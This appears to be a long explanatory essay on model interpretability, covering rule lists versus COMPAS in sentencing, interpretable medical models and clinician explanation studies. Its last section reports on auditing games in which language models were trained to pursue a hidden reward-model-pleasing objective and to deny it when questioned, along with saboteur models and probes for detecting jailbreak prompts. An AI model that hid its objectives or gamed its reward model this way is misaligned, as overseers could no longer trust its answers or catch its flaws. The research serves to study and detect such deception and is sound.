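With λ set at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce errors by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS calculates the best score that each partial list could lead to and discards those that cannot beat the best list found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list it could have built from the same conditions scores better on the data used to build it. For the Broward data, it produced this list:

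| Order | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18–20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | Otherwise, more than 3 prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

A hypothetical 22-year-old man with three prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second predicts that he will be arrested. If two of the offences belong to someone else with a similar name, correcting his file would change the prediction. He could also object that a man of 24 with the same record would get the opposite prediction, and question whether age should matter so much.

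The rules would also have let Loomis make his complaint about the use of sex more specific, since the first rule covers a 19-year-old man with no record but not a woman of the same age with no record. The rules would probably not have given him a more favourable prediction, because his 12 previous arrests suggest more than three prior offences. But the judge would have seen that the prediction was based on a record he had already counted against Loomis.

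Angelino and colleagues tested such lists on defendants whose data CORELS had not used to build them. The lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average, and COMPAS was right in 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. Random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and several other complex methods did not do significantly better.

The comparison is slightly unfair to COMPAS, because CORELS was trained on data from Broward County and COMPAS was not built for that county. Models built in one place tend to predict less well elsewhere, so Wisconsin would need its own rules. A yes-or-no list also gives a judge less information than a scale from 1 to 10, but a points table can give a range of risks. Rudin shows one with five items, based on age and prior arrests, that gives risks of arrest within three years from 11.9% to 95.3%.

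### Rudin's argument

Rudin, who worked on both CORELS and the COMPAS reconstruction, uses these results to argue against opaque models in general. Her first premise is that any post-hoc explanation of an opaque model will be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether their case is one of those.

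COMPAS is an example. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. Rudin objects that the formula assumed a straight-line effect of age, so including race may have compensated for an error in how the formula treated age. If so, ProPublica's explanation named a factor that COMPAS never used. This supports the premise, but the problem arose because the COMPAS formula was secret. Anyone with access to it could have checked whether it included race.

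The second premise is that an interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful facts. To explain this, Rudin hypothesizes that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and that a large and varied collection of them probably includes a simple one.

The third premise concerns effort. Interpretable models can take more work to build, since finding the best short rule list is a hard computing problem and choosing sensible inputs takes expertise. Rudin thinks the harm from a flawed model outweighs this extra work when someone's liberty or health is at stake.

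People making high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models wherever these perform equally well. Rudin's proposal would make this a legal requirement by banning opaque models when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. In Loomis's case, the rule lists would have been evidence against COMPAS, at least after someone had built and tested a version for Wisconsin. Northpointe could have complied with the ban by publishing its formula.

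One objection is that companies would stop developing such tools if they could not keep them secret. Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe invested years of research in COMPAS, but reply that academics have built equally good models at no cost to the courts. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public. These arguments are persuasive for predicting arrests, where a replacement already exists. Rudin concedes that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from work that would benefit society.

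A regulator would also have to decide what "equally accurate" means. A one-point difference in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong predictions per million defendants. Two models can also classify people equally well while one is much better at ranking them by risk. In the LSI-R data, giving the regression ten more facts about each offender barely changed its accuracy but improved its ranking. The law would have to specify the measure and the largest acceptable gap, or vendors would choose whichever ones favoured their product.

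### Where the accuracy premise holds

The evidence for the second premise is strong for criminal records. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of research on predicting reoffending, found that simple regressions and more complex methods such as random forests performed similarly. The same was true for the FICO credit applications.

These cases favour simple models because both kinds of data contain a few strong predictors, such as past offences or missed payments, and much of what decides the outcome isn't in the file. A complex model therefore has little room to do better. It is less certain that simple models can match complex ones on tables with thousands of columns or strong interactions between facts, and the only way to find out for a new task is to build both. Rudin's experience suggests that the attempt is worthwhile. In a project to predict failures in New York's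 electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%, while being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

Even for images, where no single pixel means anything, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of known examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. However, a neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can see which two heads it matched but not whether it matched them because of shape, colour or lighting.

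The premise is weakest for language tasks. No points table or rule list can translate a contract or write a program; the models that can are very large neural networks. Some researchers are trying to build language models that are easier to interpret, but Rudin's rule would not restrict the opaque models until one of these performs as well.

### Arrest records

A transparent score can still be unfair. Suppose two 30-year-old men have each committed four thefts. Police patrol the first man's neighbourhood heavily and have arrested him all four times, but they have arrested the second man only twice. If the score counts arrests as prior offences, the third CORELS rule predicts that the first man will be arrested again and the second will not. Both men then steal once more, and the police catch only the first. Both predictions count as correct in the data, although the men behaved identically.

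Testing the rules for accuracy would not reveal this problem, because arrests are both the main input and the outcome that the rules predict. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) uses convictions instead, to reduce the bias in arrest data. This excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but the second man's uncaught thefts would still be missing.

ProPublica found that among Broward defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The CORELS rules do not mention race, but Angelino and colleagues found a similar gap in their errors. They attribute the gap to the data, in which Black defendants were younger and had more recorded crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure,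 so the gap alone does not prove that the police records are biased.

Because the rules are published, people can see what they are disputing. A defence lawyer could ask a court to ignore arrests that did not lead to a conviction, and anyone could calculate how many predictions that would change. Inspecting the model cannot show whether the police treat neighbourhoods differently, because that requires evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest.

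### COMPAS since the ruling

COMPAS remains in use. In fiscal year 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections assessed people with it starting at intake, and the results influenced which programmes they entered and how staff supervised them after release. A jail in New Mexico also uses it. The University of New Mexico's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) re-examined whether the scores predict misconduct inside the jail, because the jail's population and detention policies had changed since the previous check in 2020. Such checks address the Wisconsin court's concern about outdated tools, but they do not reveal the formula to defendants.

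The newer American law on automated decisions may not help defendants either. Colorado's act does not list criminal sentencing among the decisions it covers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) analysed data from Wisconsin's corrections department and found that sentence length may not correspond to COMPAS risk level. The Loomis ruling requires this, since the score is not supposed to affect the severity of a sentence. But the finding does not show whether a high score led judges to choose prison over probation, as Loomis believed had happened to him. Loudermilk Bhatia recommends encouraging judges to explain how they reach their decisions, much as Justice Abrahamson proposed in 2016.

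## Medical AI: what explanations do for clinicians

Hospitals use AI models to estimate risks, read scans and suggest diagnoses, usually with a clinician making the final decision. Unlike the judges who saw COMPAS scores, clinicians can examine the patient, and they often have the training to recognise a wrong prediction. Researchers and regulators have hoped that explanations would help them recognise these errors. The evidence so far suggests that explanations are most useful before a model is used in patient care, when experts have time to study it, and much less useful to clinicians treating patients.

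### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler method, logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

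The project rejected the networks anyway, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another system in the project, which learned readable if-then rules, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that few of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

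The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they had not noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, whose asthma weight anyone could find and change.

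Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that was both readable and more accurate. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, the *x*'s are 46 facts about the patient, and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f* with one subscript is a curve showing how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and the ten with two subscripts each show the joint effect of a pair of facts. A doctor can view every curve as a graph and every pair as a coloured grid. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests.

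The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Because the model adds its terms together, doctors could delete or redraw the asthma term without changing the others. In a made-up example, a patient with asthma scores −1.8 on everything else, and the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%.

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.1 | 10.9% | Sent home |
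| 0, after deletion | −1.8 | 14.2% | Admitted |
| +0.5, redrawn by doctors | −1.3 | 21.4% | Admitted |

The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they also got earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of this work, the network from the 1990s had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it, so this was the kind of unknown problem the project's researchers had worried about.

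Interpretability alone was not enough to correct the model, however. The graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but people had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see why this was dangerous. They also had to guess how far to raise the redrawn term, because the data included little about asthma patients who went home. The method becomes harder to use as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with 3,956 facts per patient and more than 4,000 terms. They examined only the most important terms for three patients.

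### Why an accuracy test would have missed the problem

The test patients came from the same data as the training patients. Asthma patients in both groups had received intensive care, and few had died. A model that predicted a low risk for them was therefore correct on the test data, and deleting the asthma term might even have lowered its measured accuracy. Data from another hospital would not have exposed the problem either if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

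The test measured how likely patients were to die given the treatment they received, while the hospital needed to know how likely they were to die if it sent them home. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

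### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

The people who found the asthma problem were studying the model itself, but a clinician on a ward sees one patient and one prediction, often with little time. An explanation could help her understand how the model works, trust it when she should, or make better decisions. Researchers often treat these as one benefit, but she can gain one without the others.

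*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) measured such effects separately in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's full formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the researchers made both versions predict the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

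In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted this, but they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see it. The result held up in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

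Information overload seems to explain much of this. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were not experts and had little at stake, so doctors might do better. Still, the explanation they saw was the model's actual, complete formula, and it did not by itself help them find the mistake.

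### Chest X-rays and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with clinicians. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

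Participants judged two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of the six. One biased version predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bones whose low density indicated the patient's age.

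| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study does not rule out a benefit. Even at the top of that range, the heatmaps would have restored about two-thirds of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the errors obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

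It is unclear why clinicians did not. They may have overlooked the heatmap, or seen it without knowing what a highlighted collarbone implied about the model. On a ward, unlike in an online survey, a doctor can order another test, but she would have less time to study the picture, and most real flaws would be less obvious than these.

Heatmaps have helped in other circumstances. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes a pilot trial in which radiologists looked for lung lesions under time pressure. Those who saw a heatmap of suspicious areas as well as a probability were better at overriding the model's mistakes than those who saw only the probability. One plausible reason for the difference is that radiologists can check the marked spot for a lesion themselves, as they do in their normal work. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to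 infer from the marked areas that the model was reasoning badly.

### Newer trials and reviews

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies' results differed sharply depending on what they measured.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
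|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, meaning less acceptance of wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figures for trust and decisions overstate the benefit of explanations. A "positive" result for trust means that clinicians trusted the model more, which is harmful if the model is wrong. Some of the decision studies compared clinicians who had a model and explanations with clinicians who had neither. For example, the review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% with neither to 88.5% with both. But the model's predictions alone had raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from explanations was not significant.

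Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. In one of the two with negative results, clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases. Both studies with positive results used systems designed to discourage quick agreement, one by presenting contrasting explanations.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. The only real-time trial in their low-risk group tested a model with heatmaps in an emergency department, where the 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses.

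Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from several fields and reached a similar conclusion with larger samples. People given a model's output and explanations did better than people working alone, but in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people given the output without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues think that examples and medical concepts may work better than heatmaps, but there is still little evidence for this.

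An average improvement can also hide people who do worse. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 when the model also showed similar images from its training data, but this further drop was not significant. Some participants did worse with the explanations. Participants became more confident, but their trust in the model did not increase significantly.

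Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they define as clinicians relying on the model when its estimate is better than their own and not when it is worse. Clinicians did this in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to copy it. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

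Explanations in fluent prose may carry a greater risk. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine*. When the AI was wrong, lay participants' accuracy dropped by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if a language model also explained it. Primary care doctors were better at resisting wrong explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This suggests that explanations can help people calibrate their trust if they know enough to criticise what they are told.

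Some studies with favourable results could not measure over-reliance, because they never gave participants a wrong prediction. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but it tested only correct advice. An explanation that made people accept every prediction would have done just as well in such a test.

### Validation instead of explanation

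If explanations help clinicians so little, regulators could approve an opaque model as they approve drugs, on evidence that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes some researchers who argue that neither trust nor transparency requires knowing how a treatment works, and others who say that clinicians mainly need to know that a system is accurate and reliable.

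In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue for regulation that has independent bodies test high-risk systems before and after deployment. They consider this more practical than explanation when a model is very complex, but would still require developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) would also change what clinicians see. They argue that clinicians need to know how reliable a model's advice is more than they need its reasons.

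The pneumonia model shows what can go wrong with this approach, because it would have passed a test on old records. A randomised trial, in which the model decides whom to admit in one group, would be much better because it would include asthma patients who went home. But even a trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 patients in the model's group have asthma. Deaths among these 100 rise from 5 to 15, while better decisions for the other 1,900 reduce deaths from 209 to 190. Total deaths fall by nine, so the trial looks like a success. Researchers would find the harm if they analysed asthma patients separately, but they need a reason to choose asthma from dozens of conditions, and in this case they found that reason in the interpretable model.

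Drug trials also miss harm to small groups. Unlike a drug's effect, however, a model's predictions depend on how a hospital keeps its records. In the pneumonia data, no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered zero. If another hospital entered the true figure, say 80, the model would be making predictions in a range where it had no training data.

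AI models can also perform worse in practice than in tests. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) tested language models that accept images and found that their diagnoses were markedly less accurate for real consultations than on public benchmarks. Adding the referring doctor's notes helped, but the models often relied too heavily on notes that were incomplete or misleading.

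Defenders of validation can fairly reply that a more realistic test revealed this problem and no explanation was needed. The objection is therefore strongest against approving a model once, on convenient data, and then letting every hospital use it. Testing at each hospital and continued monitoring would catch many failures caused by new patients or different records. But they would catch the asthma problem only after some patients had been sent home, which is a good reason for experts to examine the model first whenever they can read it.

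This favours interpretable models for records made up of separate facts, as Rudin argued in the case of criminal justice. For X-rays and ultrasound, where the best models are neural networks, oversight has to rely mainly on validation until researchers find better ways to inspect these networks.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software used in health care, and its guidance covers both testing and transparency. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cite its principles of good machine learning practice as an example of the emphasis on testing systems under diverse conditions. The University of Michigan noted in 2023 that the FDA had also called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review the reasoning. This request resembles the EU AI Act's duties toward users. But the FDA has authorised many neural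 networks that read medical images, so it does not rule out a system just because it is opaque.

Explanation matters more for software that is exempt from FDA review. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, letting their own review replace the agency's. The professionals must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently and must not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

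The experiments cast doubt on that exchange. People who are able to review the basis for a recommendation can still miss a problem, as the participants who overlooked the three bathrooms did. The best evidence on clinicians comes from imaging, so it doesn't directly show how well they review software that uses only text and test results. Even so, it would be reasonable to require a developer who wants the exemption to show that clinicians notice when the software's recommendations are wrong.

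### Method, attention and approval

Some of these failures come from the explanation method. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not which feature there mattered or whether that feature was a good reason for it. A language model can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Better interpretability research could help with both problems, for example by showing clinicians that the network is using bone density as a sign of age.

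The apartment-price experiments isolate a failure of attention. Participants had the exact formula, so no advance in interpretability would have given them a more faithful explanation, and a simple warning removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Asking clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's might help, although it takes time and only the apartment-price experiments support it here. The result from Jabbour and colleagues probably combines both failures, and the study's design can't separate them.

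Approval rules are flawed if they let a regulator accept accuracy on past records as proof that a model is safe for choosing treatments, or accept an explanation without evidence that anyone can use it. A better rule would require testing clinicians and the model together, including on cases the model gets wrong. It would also require separate results for patients treated with and without the model's explanations, so that hospitals could see whether the explanations made a difference.

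## An audit with a known answer: finding a hidden objective in a language model

Experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations help, because the researchers know which predictions are wrong. Researchers who study the inside of a large language model usually have no known answers to check their findings against. If they find a pattern in the activations and label it "deception", they can't look up whether the label is right. If they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is harmless or they missed something. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote that it was unclear how well one popular method works because there was no known truth to compare its results with.

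An auditing game has a known answer because one team deliberately trains a model to have a problem. Other teams then try to find the problem without being told what it is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a game in early 2025, and Samuel Marks and colleagues reported it that March in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

### Training a model to please its grader

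Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment. A chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws instead of helping its users. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude an exaggerated form of this problem. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when users would not want the result.

Researchers trained the model in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then trained the model to act on the biases, and finally to keep the objective secret when questioned. Another of the biases was that reward models heavily penalise answers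 that admit to flaws caused by training, so secrecy also served the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the three stages, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

Both groups left five biases out of the second stage. The Llama version had only read about these five, but it exploited them too, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

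The third stage worked well, cutting the Llama version's rate of confession to nearly zero even when the questioner already knew the secret. In one test conversation, the model had added film recommendations to an explanation of photosynthesis, and the user asked why. Before the third stage, the model attributed them to biases in the reward models used to train it, but afterwards it called them valuable suggestions.

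### Four teams and their tools

Four teams investigated Anthropic's original model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts through an API and read the answers. VentureBeat reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits took human teams "a few days".

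The methods differ in the access they require. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* summarises what the teams learned from the training data and the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues give figures for two methods that use only text.

| Method | Access needed | Original model | Llama version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model write the user's next message | Control of the prompt format | 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases | Almost none did |
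| Make the model continue a text about "the assistant" | Control of the prompt format | 11.4% of samples did | Almost none did |
| Search the training data by meaning | Training data | Sometimes found the documents about the biases | Not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Led auditors to the same documents | Found a relevant feature, but no team ran an audit |

The first two methods exploit a gap in the original model's training. It had learned to hide its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as someone else. Even a rate of 1.2% is useful, since an auditor who draws 100 samples has about a 70% chance of getting at least one that reveals something, though she still has to recognise it among the ordinary messages.

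### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that most neurons seemed to mix many unrelated words and concepts, which lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network meant to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the language model, without specifying which concepts it should find.

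The encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list *f*, which gives the strength of each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each *W* is a table of learned weights and each *b* a list of learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

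$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^{2}+\lambda\times\text{number of active features}$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features, and λ sets how heavily that counts. Some versions penalise the features' total strength instead of their number. The penalty makes the autoencoder rebuild each token's activations from only a few features instead of an unreadable mixture of many, and those few are more likely to match concepts that people recognise.

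For example, suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, each as a different combination of the two.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Geography | −0.6 | −0.8 |

If cooking is present at strength 5, the activations are −3 and 4. Neither activation alone represents cooking. Suppose the autoencoder has learned these three combinations and its constants are zero. For each concept, the encoder multiplies the two activations by the weights in the table and adds the results. It gets −3 for training rewards, 5 for cooking and −1.4 for geography. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, leaving only cooking, and the decoder rebuilds −3 and 4 exactly.

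The method can also miss a concept that the model is representing. If training rewards are also present, at strength 2, the activations become −1 and 4. The encoder now computes −1 for training rewards, 3.8 for cooking and −2.6 for geography, so its output again includes only cooking, and anyone relying on the features would conclude that the model was representing only a recipe.

Features also come without labels. Smith and colleagues describe the usual way to add them. A language model reads passages that activate a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and describes what the activating passages have in common. It then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages, and researchers test the description by comparing the predictions with the real values. The process has to be automated because there are too many features to label by hand. Anthropic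 found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### From a feature to the training documents

According to United Nations University, auditors in Anthropic's game picked out relevant features in the model's activations and used them to find the synthetic documents about reward models. In some cases this worked where a search of the data by meaning had failed.

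The Llama version provides an example of such a trail. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded how strongly each feature responded at the token that marks the assistant's turn, summed the responses over all their training prompts, and examined the 20 strongest features. Feature 30277 was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. These habits have no obvious connection, but the same feature also responded to the synthetic documents that described them. An investigator who followed it from the odd behaviour to the documents could have read what the habits had in common, then asked the model for a few recipes to check whether it added chocolate.

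However, an auditor skimming feature labels for signs of a hidden objective could easily have skipped feature 30277, because in the original Llama model it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, along with some text about machine learning. Anthropic's auditors had an advantage because their autoencoder's training data included the synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder, and they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden objective.

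### What made the game easier than a real audit

All three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed. Searching the data sometimes led to the same documents without any interpretability method. The fourth team's failure suggests that prompts and answers alone may not be enough, though one team is very little evidence. This matters for outside auditors, who might get no more access than that.

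Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. These results are better evidence that the tools contributed, but the success rates may be too high because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents.

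The synthetic documents, which stated the biases in plain English, are the most artificial part of the game. A real chatbot that learned to exploit its reward model would probably do so from the scores on a huge number of answers, and its training data might contain no description of the objective that a feature could lead auditors to. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and that sparse autoencoders helped little with either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help with ones that arise naturally.

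The teams also knew there was something to find, so they could keep looking until they found it. A game in which every model has a hidden objective can't measure how often an audit wrongly flags models without one. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit detects three-quarters of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. It would flag 15 models with a hidden objective and 98 without one.

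Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, addressed this by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign ones. An auditor classified all five correctly within two hours by reading transcripts of the models' behaviour, not by studying their activations. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, yet the automated part of the audit identified only one of the three on its own.

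### Probes beat autoencoders at DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task where they could compare them with a simpler method. The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s=w\cdot x+b$$

If *s* is above a threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. Researchers train the weights on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

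They used a version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and 4,046 training prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from different collections. Some contained kinds of jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training prompts. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the hardest test, so it scored nearly every harmful prompt higher than nearly every harmless one. The researchers had expected autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. But the best single feature didn't classify even the training prompts well. Combinations of about 20 features did, but they were distinctly worse than the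 probe on the hardest test. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

This is partly because autoencoders lose information. When the researchers trained a probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its performance on the hardest test fell by 0.048. In the two-neuron example, for instance, the autoencoder missed the training rewards, but a probe that adds neuron 1 to three-quarters of neuron 2 would have found them. It gives 0 for cooking alone and 2 for cooking with training rewards.

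The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences from the data, which probably improved the probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems.

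These results are consistent with Anthropic's. A probe can only detect something its makers have already thought of and collected examples of, and nobody in the auditing game could have labelled examples of an objective they hadn't guessed. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were promising for exploring puzzling behaviour, and gave Anthropic's game as an example. But once investigators know what to look for, a probe seems the better choice for routine monitoring, and it uses far fewer resources.

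### DeepMind's change of direction

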